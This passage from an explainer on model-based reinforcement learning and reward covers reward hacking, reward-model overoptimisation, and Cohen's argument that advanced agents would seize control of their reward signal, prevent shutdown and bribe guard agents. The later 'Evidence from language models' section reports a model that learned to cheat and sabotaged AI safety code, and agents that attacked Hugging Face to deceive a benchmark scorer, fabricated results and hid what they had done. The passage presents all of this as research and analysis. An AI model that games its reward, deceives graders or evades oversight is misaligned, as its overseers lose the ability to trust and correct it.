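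Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem in *MOPO*, using recordings of a simulated four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead. They changed the reward so that the robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. Under the new reward, the recorded episodes scored 867 on average. A policy trained with a learned model scored 14, although the same model-based method works well when it can keep collecting data. When they added a penalty for uncertain predictions, the resulting policy scored 2,531, more than any recorded episode.

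### Better predictions without better control

The model and the planner also have different objectives. The model is trained to maximise the log-likelihood of recorded transitions, while the planner maximises expected return. The likelihood counts every recorded transition equally, including those that don't affect the reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem and measured its effects.

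"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compared 1,000 learned models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a running robot called the half-cheetah. On data from expert runs, models that assigned the data a higher likelihood tended to lead to more reward when used for control. On data that covered the whole range of states, there was no clear trend.

In another experiment, researchers deliberately searched for a bad model of the cart. They changed only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood slightly improved. Ordinary training does not search for such models, but its objective does not rule them out.

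Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Dual-Frontier* that an arbitrarily small prediction error can reverse a close decision, as an error of 0.02 did for the parcel robot. Conversely, a model can be completely wrong about the next state and still give the exact value of every policy, if its errors concern only details that do not affect reward.

One response is to train the model on what matters for the task. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions close to an expert's path, and the cart needed less data to learn. But this requires knowing a good path in advance, and control got worse when the training data stayed too close to that path. MuZero avoids part of the mismatch by training its model to predict rewards and values, but such specialisation can become a weakness. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues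 that the mismatch is often tolerable for a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Wei, Lambert and colleagues, surveys the proposed solutions and describes the best way to learn a model as unresolved.

### Ensembles and short rollouts

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, each on a different random sample of the data. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful but may differ elsewhere, so their disagreement is a rough measure of uncertainty. Janner and colleagues pick one member at random for each predicted step, so a policy gains little from an error that only one member makes. An ensemble requires extra training, and it cannot reveal an error that all its members share. For example, if every model predicts that higher speed is always better,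 they will all agree on 5 metres per second.

Janner and colleagues combined an ensemble with short rollouts in model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). It resembles Dyna, but the model can predict several steps ahead:

1. Act in the real environment, record what happens, and regularly retrain the ensemble on the records.
2. Pick many recorded states at random, and from each let the model predict the next k steps under the current policy.
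3. Update the policy on the predicted steps with SAC, a model-free method.

Because every rollout starts from a real state, the agent can learn about the end of a 1,000-step task without predicting the first 990 steps. On the four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC alone did after 3 million. On the hopping robot, the best results came from lengthening rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. The model's predicted returns were generally lower than the real ones, which suggests that the policy was not exploiting the model's errors.

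In the researchers' first theoretical analysis, the best rollout length k was zero, meaning no use of the model at all. They had assumed the worst case for how the model would generalise to a new policy. Short rollouts were justified in theory only after they put in the measured rate at which errors grew.

Short rollouts take computing time. MBPO makes 20 to 40 policy updates for every real step, and *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) reports that it needs 2.5 to 5 times as many updates as SAC, plus time to generate the rollouts. The agent also loses much of the foresight a model could offer, since anything beyond k steps affects the policy only through a learned value. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) therefore adapts the length of each rollout to an estimate of where the model is reliable. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), once the model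 is good enough, the training data often contain 5 to 20 times as many predicted steps as real ones, but the real steps remain essential for limiting the model's bias.

### Penalties for uncertainty

When the agent cannot collect new data, it can treat uncertainty as a cost. MOPO, the method of Yu and colleagues, trains the policy in the learned model with the reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

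where u(s, a) estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each network in MOPO's ensemble predicts an average outcome and a standard deviation around it, and u is the largest of those standard deviations. Suppose λ is 1 and the robot's model predicts 10 points for a fast trip, with a u of 4, and 8 points for a normal one, with a u of 0.5. The penalised rewards are 6.0 and 7.5, so the robot chooses the normal trip.

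Yu and colleagues proved that if u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, a policy's real return is at least as high as its penalised return in the model. A policy that scores well after the penalty will therefore do well in reality, provided that the reward itself is right. However, the version of u used in practice is not guaranteed to be as large as the true error, and users set λ by hand. Because u includes ordinary randomness, it also penalises actions whose outcomes are unpredictable but well understood.

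MOPO beat MBPO in 11 of 12 tests on simulated robots and was the best of six methods in 6 of them. It failed badly on one set of recordings that mixed expert runs of the hopping robot with weaker ones. On a scale where an expert scores 100, MOPO scored 24, MBPO 56 and simple imitation 112.

Kidambi and colleagues' method, MOReL, uses a sharper boundary. It divides all combinations of state and action into known ones, where the model can be trusted to be accurate, and unknown ones. If the policy tries an unknown combination during training, the model sends it to an artificial state called HALT, where it receives a reward of −κ at every step forever. The policy therefore learns to avoid unknown combinations.

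This protection lowers the return most when the best policy has to take unknown actions early. If the data determine the known transitions almost exactly and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the loss compared with the best policy is at most 2γᵀ / (1 − γ), where T is the step at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. With γ at 0.95, the largest possible return is 20, and the loss is at most 0.24 if T is 100 and at most 24 if T is 10. In experiments, MOReL had the best results in 12 of 20 benchmark settings, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

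Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over a fixed boundary because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to states that the data covers. Both approaches remain in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in uncertain regions, much as MOReL does. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO to train policies for real robots from recorded data.

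### Staying close to the data, or collecting more

Another safeguard is to penalise the policy for acting differently from whoever produced the data, as Dreamer 4's KL penalty does. The penalty needs no estimate of the model's error, and it works well when the recordings are too uniform to support a good model. On recordings of a partly trained walking robot, a model-free method of this kind scored 81, while MOPO scored 18.

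A policy kept close to the recorded behaviour cannot improve on it much. Yu and colleagues took recordings of the half-cheetah running and changed the reward to favour jumping as well as running. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. The best method that stayed close to the recorded behaviour averaged 1,070, and MOPO averaged 4,017. Kidambi and colleagues add that staying close to the recorded actions can be needlessly cautious, since a policy may combine familiar states and actions in a new way that the model predicts well.

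The most direct remedy is to collect data where the model is unsure. Plan2Explore rewards an agent for reaching states where its models disagree, and WAKER gathers data in the environments where it estimates the model's error to be highest. Both methods favour uncertainty, whereas MOPO penalises it. The right choice depends on whether the agent can safely discover its errors by acting.

Collecting new data requires real trials, some of them dangerous, and much of the data may be irrelevant to the task. *Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested Plan2Explore on ten simulated manipulation tasks, where it succeeded in 5% of attempts on average. R2-Dreamer, a recent agent of the Dreamer type, succeeded in 60%, and the paper's own agent, SDI, in 84%. Until its first success, SDI seeks states where different action sequences lead to different predicted returns, so it ignores unfamiliar details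 that don't affect the reward.

### When to trust the model

During training, SDI's planner searches for a promising sequence of actions, starting with 256 candidates and refining them over four rounds. The agent then makes four new rollouts of the winning plan and four of the actions its policy would have taken. It follows the plan only if the plan's average return exceeds the policy's by more than twice the standard deviation of the policy's returns.

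The new rollouts counter the optimiser's curse. The winning plan may have won because of lucky random draws during the search, and that luck does not carry over to the new rollouts. But errors in the model affect every rollout, including the new ones, and Tran and Yu acknowledge that their rule cannot detect these errors.

To measure how often planning helps, they restored a simulator to the same state and tried both the plan and the policy's choice. Only about a third of plans gave a better result than the policy. Among the tenth of plans with the largest predicted advantage relative to the variation, only 42% did.

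The rule nevertheless improved the outcome. From 1,054 states where the policy alone would have failed, planning succeeded 44 times with the rule and 25 times without it. From 746 states where the policy would have succeeded, planning caused 13 failures with the rule and 31 without it. Planning without the rule therefore caused slightly more failures than it prevented. On three precision tasks, agents trained with the rule succeeded 53% of the time on average, compared with 32% for agents that always followed the plan. The drawback is that the agent must run a full search at every step where planning is active, even if it then rejects the plan.

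Zhu and colleagues apply a similar test to language agents. The agent first writes a tool call, such as a request to a database. A world model, Qwen-AgentWorld, then proposes a revised call and predicts its consequences. Their method, Dual-Frontier, accepts the revision only if

S − B − ξ > 0

where S is the predicted improvement, B is a bound on the world model's error and ξ is a bound on the error from using a limited number of predictions. The table shows the percentage of tasks that an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B completed on three tool-use benchmarks.

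| When the agent accepts a revision | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 69.1 | 65.0 | 56.3 |
| Always | 22.5 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| Under a pessimistic rule | 41.6 | 94.3 | 90.9 |
| Under Dual-Frontier | 78.1 | 98.6 | 98.1 |

The same world model slightly improved the agent's performance on two benchmarks and greatly reduced it on the third. On BFCL v4, even with the pessimistic rule, the agent did much worse than without a world model. A second agent, based on Qwen3 8B, showed the same pattern on BFCL v4. It scored 76.4% alone, 21.9% when it always accepted and 79.4% with Dual-Frontier.

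The method sets B by comparing earlier predictions with known results, so its guarantee covers only requests similar to the earlier ones. Confirming an improvement half as large takes about four times as much data. In small simulated worlds where Zhu and colleagues could calculate every true outcome, the test cut the share of harmful decisions from 5.1% to 0.3%.

They also proved that an agent's record of failures may not show whether the world model or the planner is at fault. Suppose the parcel robot always takes the long route and earns less than it could. Its model may underestimate the value of an untried shortcut, or its planner may have failed to find a shortcut that the model values correctly. The robot's trips look the same in both cases. In tests with pairs of worlds that differed only in the effect of one untried action, guesses based on the record alone were right about half the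 time, no better than chance. Once the researchers' system had tried that action, it identified the cause every time.

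## Maximising the reward signal instead of doing the task

A perfect world model would remove the errors that a planner exploits, but it would not correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. Suppose the parcel robot's operator wants customers to receive their parcels, and gives the robot 10 points each time it scans a label at the right door. If the robot waits for the customer, each delivery takes ten minutes and it earns 60 points an hour. If it scans the label and leaves the parcel in the rain, each delivery takes two minutes and it earns 300 points an hour. A robot that predicts these results more accurately will choose the second method more reliably.

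The scan is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Leaving the parcels outside is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cite a discouraging 2022 result by Joar Skalse and colleagues. Skalse's group called a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They showed that, apart from trivial cases, an unhackable proxy has to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

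An agent might also interfere with whatever measures its success. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a board-game program that tampers with the sensor counting its score. If a person supplies the reward, the agent would have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. The paper notes that such problems might not occur in the simple systems of the time, or might be easy to correct there, but could become more severe in agents that act over longer periods.

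### Optimising a learned reward too far

The reward model in RLHF is a proxy too, since it only predicts which answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a model is trained to score ever higher on such a proxy. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels.

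The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy. They used either PPO or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the gold score follows

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

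best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets the initial gain and β determines how soon the decline begins. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5, which is a divergence of 20. By the time d reaches 12.2, the whole gain has gone. Whatever the values of α and β, reinforcement learning loses its gain at 2.7 times the distance of its peak, and best-of-n at twice the distance of its own.

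The optimiser's curse explains part of the shortfall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise with a quarter of the gold score's variance, 80% of any rise in the proxy would be real. Such noise slows the improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may give higher scores to longer answers without limit, and the policy then writes far too much.

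In these experiments, a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, but it did not raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Larger reward models and more comparisons did help. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Fresh human judgements should also help. If developers split the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the gold score should rise by βd ln k, according to the formula. In the example, four rounds would raise the score at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to 4.3. Gao and colleagues derived this result under simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

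The policies in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" were versions of GPT-3, which could not deliberately manipulate a reward model. The paper warns that its formulas might break down for models that could. Its gold model also leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

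Aouad and colleagues calculated how the amount of preference data limits the gain. In their model, the improvement in true reward over the original policy is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, then 600 comparisons limit the gain to 3.8σ and 300,000 limit it to 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only 37%. The limit on useful divergence rises from about 7 to about 13.

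In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best gold score grew in proportion to the square root of ln M, as predicted. For the smallest proxy model, growth in proportion to ln M fitted the results almost as well. The tests only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so they don't show whether the same law holds when training changes the policy. Aouad and colleagues mention ensembles of reward models and pessimistic scoring as ways to reduce over-optimisation.

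### Two explanations of the same reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a problem would remain even with a perfect measure of success. In the Hear This Idea episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

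The agent has to learn what produces its reward. The reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera records, and both explanations fit all its past data because the two numbers have always been equal. If someone held a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, the reward would be the number on the paper.

The argument has six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out early in each game what earns points.
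2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for information that is worth the cost.
3. It does not start out regarding the box explanation as vastly more likely than the camera explanation.
4. Testing which explanation is right costs little.
5. If the agent has a wide enough range of actions, some plan would probably give it secure control of the signal.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat people in a contest for that control, if it is possible to win.

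A small calculation shows how the second, third and fourth premises interact. Suppose doing the task earns 0.8 per step. A step spent holding up a piece of paper with a 1 on it earns 1 if reward follows the camera and nothing if it follows the box. The agent gives the camera explanation a probability q and has n steps left. If it tries the paper once and then does whatever works better, it can expect

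qn + (1 − q) × 0.8(n − 1)

compared with 0.8n if it never tries. The test is worthwhile when n is greater than 4(1 − q)/q. That is 36 steps if q is 0.1, and 3,996 if q is 0.001. If q is one in a billion, the agent needs about 4 billion steps. As with AIXI's risky action, the result depends on the prior and on how far ahead the agent plans. The calculation also assumes that nobody punishes the test.

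Cohen accepts that some agents do not meet the premises. A chess program would not meet the third premise, because "winning earns reward" is a much simpler theory than one involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates a game. An agent that counts only its next few rewards would not meet the fourth, because a test would take too much of that short period.

An agent that has learned that reward follows the camera can get the most reward by permanently controlling what the camera sees. People would switch off an agent they caught doing this, so a successful plan has to prevent them from intervening. The agent would also always have a reason to acquire more resources, because they can further lower its risk of losing control, for example from one in a million to one in ten million. People need some of the same resources to grow food, and Cohen concludes that the agent would win the competition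 for them and everyone would die.

He also considers two simple safeguards. Operators could press a button to mark rewards that don't count, but the agent could then conclude that reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. Operators could also use other AI agents as guards, but if the guards maximise reward too, a more capable agent could offer them permanent maximum reward in return for not interfering.

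In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more if developers deploy human-level AI by 2070. That figure combines his personal estimates of how likely laws, enforcement and luck are to prevent a catastrophe, so a reader can accept the argument without accepting the number.

### An agent with nothing to gain outside the room

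*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) had already proposed a design that removes the incentive to seize control. Its agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It writes text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. BoMAI maximises only the rewards of the current episode. The episode ends before the door can open, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. BoMAI therefore cannot affect the outside world until its rewards for the episode are final, so gaining power outside the room cannot increase them.

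BoMAI's weak point is that it has to learn its world model. It might learn a model in which its reward is whatever the computer's memory contains, and then persuade the operator to start a process after leaving the room that would alter that memory. To penalise such models, the design gives each world model a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the model uses to work out what happens during an episode and β is now a number between 0 and 1. Tracking events outside the room should take more memory than treating the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. If β is 0.5, a model that needs 20 extra memory cells gets about a millionth of the prior weight of one that doesn't.

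Cohen and colleagues proved that, with a severe enough penalty, BoMAI will almost certainly end up planning only with models in which affecting the outside world earns it nothing. The proof makes two main assumptions:

- The true environment is among those that BoMAI considers. This requires such a large set of models that no computer could run the algorithm.
- Any accurate model in which an episode's rewards depend on its effects outside the room needs more memory than the true model.

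The room must also be completely sealed and the computer safe from tampering. Even then, the theorem does not guarantee safety while BoMAI is still learning.

BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the human mentor who chooses its actions in some episodes, mostly early ones. But its reward depends on the operator's judgement, so it has an incentive to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure tolerable because people can discover it and try again. The design also rules out work that requires acting outside the room or planning beyond one episode.

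### Reward as a goal or as a training signal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily make reward its goal. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, he says, and the trained policy may have quite different aims. The presenter of Hear This Idea compares this to breeding from whichever dog does best at a task. Its descendants may be good at the task without knowing that anyone was selecting them.

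The mathematics of policy gradients supports part of this view. In REINFORCE's update, the return determines how much the parameters change, but the policy receives only the state as input. If the parcel robot never tampers with its scanner during training, no update directly rewards tampering. But if it tampers once by accident and earns a high return, the update makes tampering more likely.

Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to discover its goal while doing them. In an unfamiliar video game, the agent must treat the score as evidence of what to do, and Cohen sees no difference between this and deliberately maximising the score. He argues that an agent that learned this strategy would find that it also works in other settings. According to Cohen, his critics rely on the fact that people do not try to maximise the reward signals in their own brains. He answers that people also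 have innate drives, so they are poor evidence about agents shaped by reward alone.

Cohen's argument applies most clearly to agents such as AIXI, which predict reward and search for the actions that maximise it. LawZero's profile *Michael Cohen* likewise limits his finding to advanced systems that learn a world model and use it to plan far ahead. Turner's argument best fits a model-free policy trained on a narrow task, which does not need to represent how its reward is calculated.

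Language models trained with reward have features of both. Their training does not require them to predict reward, but they learn about tests, graders and scoring programs from their pretraining data and can reason about these during a task. Theory alone does not show whether they will use that knowledge to complete the task or to deceive the grader.

### Evidence from language models

Anthropic studied the wider effects of reward hacking in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). The researchers trained a pretrained model on documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on real training tasks that were vulnerable to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to programming rewards. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried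 to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations but left problems in agentic tasks. Training prompts that presented cheating as acceptable worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but the misconduct no longer spread to other settings. This supports Turner's point that reward alone does not determine what a policy learns, since similar rewards had different effects under different instructions. The study does not show how often models learn to cheat in ordinary training, because the documents made cheating more likely.

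A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

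Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. They had found an illegitimate way to produce the required answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained those answers. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented the check the agents expected, so they could have passed without the attack.

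Some of this behaviour closely matches Cohen's first two premises. The agents formed hypotheses about what would earn a passing score and gathered information to test them. But some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to inform the other agents, which an agent maximising only its own score would have little reason to do.

The incident also involved less capable agents than Cohen had in mind. In the interview, he doubted that an agent too weak to take over the world would interfere with its reward, because people would shut it down. OpenAI's agents could not prevent a shutdown, but this may not have deterred them because each had a single task to pass, and being shut down afterwards would not affect its score.

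It is unclear whether the agents valued the score itself. Training that rewards persistence on difficult tasks could produce similar behaviour, and an agent given an impossible task could pass only by deceiving the scorer. The evidence is also limited, because METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long records to analyse. It relied heavily on AI agents for this analysis, and describes them as often unreliable. The agents on the message board were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, and METR did not investigate earlier incidents during training.

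The incident shows that replacing a learned reward model with an automatic check does not fully solve the problem, because an agent can try to deceive the check. Developers can correct faults that they notice, as Anthropic did with the tasks that rewarded guessing passwords. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a report of 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes fabricating results or trying to hide what they had done. METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether specific reinforcement learning training caused the behaviour.

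Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, has long warned that AI systems could take over. One reason for concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they may learn to game the grading. The July incident supports the concern about grading, but it provides little evidence about whether a takeover is likely or how soon it could happen.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less critical work, and that a system that misinterprets its objectives would fail at this earlier stage. OpenAI's agents did reveal their faults during an evaluation, as this view predicts, but they attacked another company in the process. An agent that learns how its evaluators work may also pass their tests without being reliable.

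## The case that this leads to general intelligence

Reward hacking matters most if maximising reward produces highly capable agents. The argument that it can produce general intelligence has three premises: a reward can express any goal, an agent that maximises reward in a rich environment has to develop perception, language and social skill, and an agent can learn more from its own experience than from human data. AIXI supports a version of this argument for agents with unlimited computing power, but these premises concern agents that people could build.

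### Expressing a goal as a reward

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues explain that if both are right, solving reinforcement learning would also solve AI.

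Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles that lead to different histories with known probabilities. A reward expresses the goal if it ranks all policies in the same order as the preferences do. Both the reward and the discount factor may depend only on the latest observation and action, a restriction that makes the reward a Markov reward. They proved that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences obey five axioms:

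1. Completeness: of any two gambles, either one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
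5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event t before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on the event.

The first four are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that some number u measures how good each history is, and that the best gamble has the highest expected u. A designer could then define each reward as the change in u, but calculating it might require a memory of everything that had happened so far. The fifth axiom removes that requirement, because it implies

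u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where h is what follows the event t. This has the same form as the Bellman equation. Suppose one possible afternoon is worth 10 points to the parcel robot and another is worth 4. A morning delivery with a reward of 3 and a γ of 0.9 makes the whole day worth 12.0 or 6.6. The gap shrinks from 6.0 to 5.4, but the better afternoon is still better. Under this axiom, nothing that has already happened can reverse the ranking of what might come next.

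### A task that no Markov reward can express

Some simple tasks violate the fifth axiom. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment with two states and two actions, where the task is to take a different action in each state.

Suppose the parcel robot goes back and forth between a front door and a back door, and can knock or ring at each. The customer wants to tell the doors apart by sound, so the robot should knock at one and ring at the other, and either way round will do. Let K₁ and R₁ be the rewards for knocking and ringing at the front, and K₂ and R₂ the rewards at the back. For one round trip, the four policies earn

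knock, then ring: K₁ + γR₂

ring, then knock: R₁ + γK₂

knock twice: K₁ + γK₂

ring twice: R₁ + γR₂

The first two policies are acceptable and the last two are not, but both pairs earn the same total reward. If each acceptable policy earned 10, the unacceptable ones would earn 20 between them, so at least one of those would earn 10 or more. No choice of the four rewards can therefore make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones.

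If both acceptable policies are optimal, then knocking and ringing are both optimal at each door. Any mixture of optimal choices is also optimal, so knocking twice is optimal too. Abel and colleagues give another example, in which an agent on a grid may choose any direction but should then keep to it.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share of sets without one tended to grow as the acceptable policies became less alike.

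The two-door problem can be solved by including in the robot's state what it did at the last door. A reward of 1 for doing something different then makes only the two acceptable policies optimal. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel's group later resolved its counterexample by enlarging the state in this way. The restriction therefore matters less for agents such as language models, which already take a long record of past events as input.

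Abel also shows that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This result is more troubling for a general agent, because a designer who does not know where the agent will act may be unable to write the reward in advance. Goals that satisfy Bowling's axioms avoid this problem. They are preferences between histories and do not depend on the environment, so the same reward works in every environment.

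### Several values and one number

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues object that intelligent agents have to balance conflicting objectives, and that a single number cannot always represent the balance. Suppose the parcel robot scores its plans from 0 to 10 for speed and for care. A reckless plan scores 10 and 0, a very slow one 0 and 10, and a balanced one 4 and 4. A weighted average never selects the balanced plan, because whatever the weights, one of the extreme plans averages at least 5 and the balanced plan averages 4. But a customer who judges each plan by its lower score would choose the balanced one.

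One reply is that a reward can be something other than a weighted average. The operator could set the robot's reward after each delivery to the lower of the two scores, which would give the balanced plan 4 points and the others none.

This reply does not work for strict priorities, in which safety always comes first and speed only breaks ties. If an injury loses the robot a million points and a faster trip gains it one, the robot will accept an extra injury risk of just under one in a million to save time. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never to zero. Strict priorities violate the continuity axiom. Intelligence may not require them, since people cross roads to save a few minutes, but a developer might still want a safety rule that no gain in speed can outweigh.

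Limits on averages violate the independence axiom. Suppose the operator allows the robot to damage at most 1% of parcels on average:

| Route | Points | Parcels damaged |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1% |
| B | 6 | 2% |
| C | 2 | 0% |

A is better than B because B breaks the limit on damaged parcels. But a coin flip between B and C is better than one between A and C, because it earns an average of 4 points instead of 3 and damages only 1% of parcels, which is allowed. Mixing each option with C has reversed the preference. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with such limits do not always fit their definition of a goal.

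An agent that dislikes variable results may need memory to act well. Suppose chance first gives an agent 0 or 1 points, and the agent then chooses 0 or 1 more. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received so that the total is always 1, which requires remembering the first result. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve risk, and modal tasks. A modal task, such as "always be able to get back to the charger", depends on what an agent could do as well as on what it does.

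*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject the idea that some values cannot be compared. Someone might be unable to say whether an act of justice is better or worse than an act of mercy, yet not consider them equally good. If the two were equally good, slightly improving one would make it the better choice, but for many people it would not. The completeness axiom rules out such cases.

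Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that although evolution selects only for reproduction, animals pursue food, water and company and avoid pain. These needs operate on different timescales, and food is worth more to a hungry animal. But a single reward can also depend on the animal's state, including its hunger, so changing priorities alone do not refute the hypothesis.

They also consider the reply that an agent with one external reward could construct several internal rewards to serve it, much as evolution equipped animals with hunger and thirst. They answer that such an agent would have to modify its own structure, and that designers can more easily specify several rewards from the start. This is an argument about good engineering, and it has some force because an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when its priorities change, and people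 can see which trade-off led to a bad decision.

The reward hypothesis therefore holds for consistent goals that allow trade-offs, if the state contains enough information about the past. A suitable reward may still be hard to write down. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark about the difficulty of deciding how much reward a household robot should lose for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

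### Abilities that nobody rewards directly

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a bolder claim than the reward hypothesis, which concerns the goals a reward can express. It argues that an agent pursuing a single reward in a rich environment will develop abilities such as object recognition and correct grammar, because they are useful for almost any goal. A designer could reward these abilities directly, but on this view does not need to.

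Their main example is a squirrel whose only reward is avoiding hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about where they are. They apply the same reasoning to several abilities:

- Perception: supervised learning usually aims for the fewest labelling errors, but the cost of mistaking a crocodile for a log depends on whether the animal is about to swim. The animal can also take a second look, which costs time and energy. Reward takes both costs into account.
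- Social skill: an agent that can predict and influence others usually earns more reward. It may learn to bluff, or to exploit a weak opponent against whom the standard solution of game theory would play safe.
- Language: a warning helps a listener avoid harm, and a request can bring food. No collection of text covers everything that people may need to say, for example to bring a new disease under control.
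- General intelligence: the Legg–Hutter measure averages performance over many environments, but Silver and colleagues argue that a single environment as varied as the natural world would be enough, because it keeps setting new subgoals.

The theorems about world models give the last point some support, but only for agents that are competent at many different goals. The thesis therefore depends on the environment being rich enough that pursuing one goal requires achieving many others.

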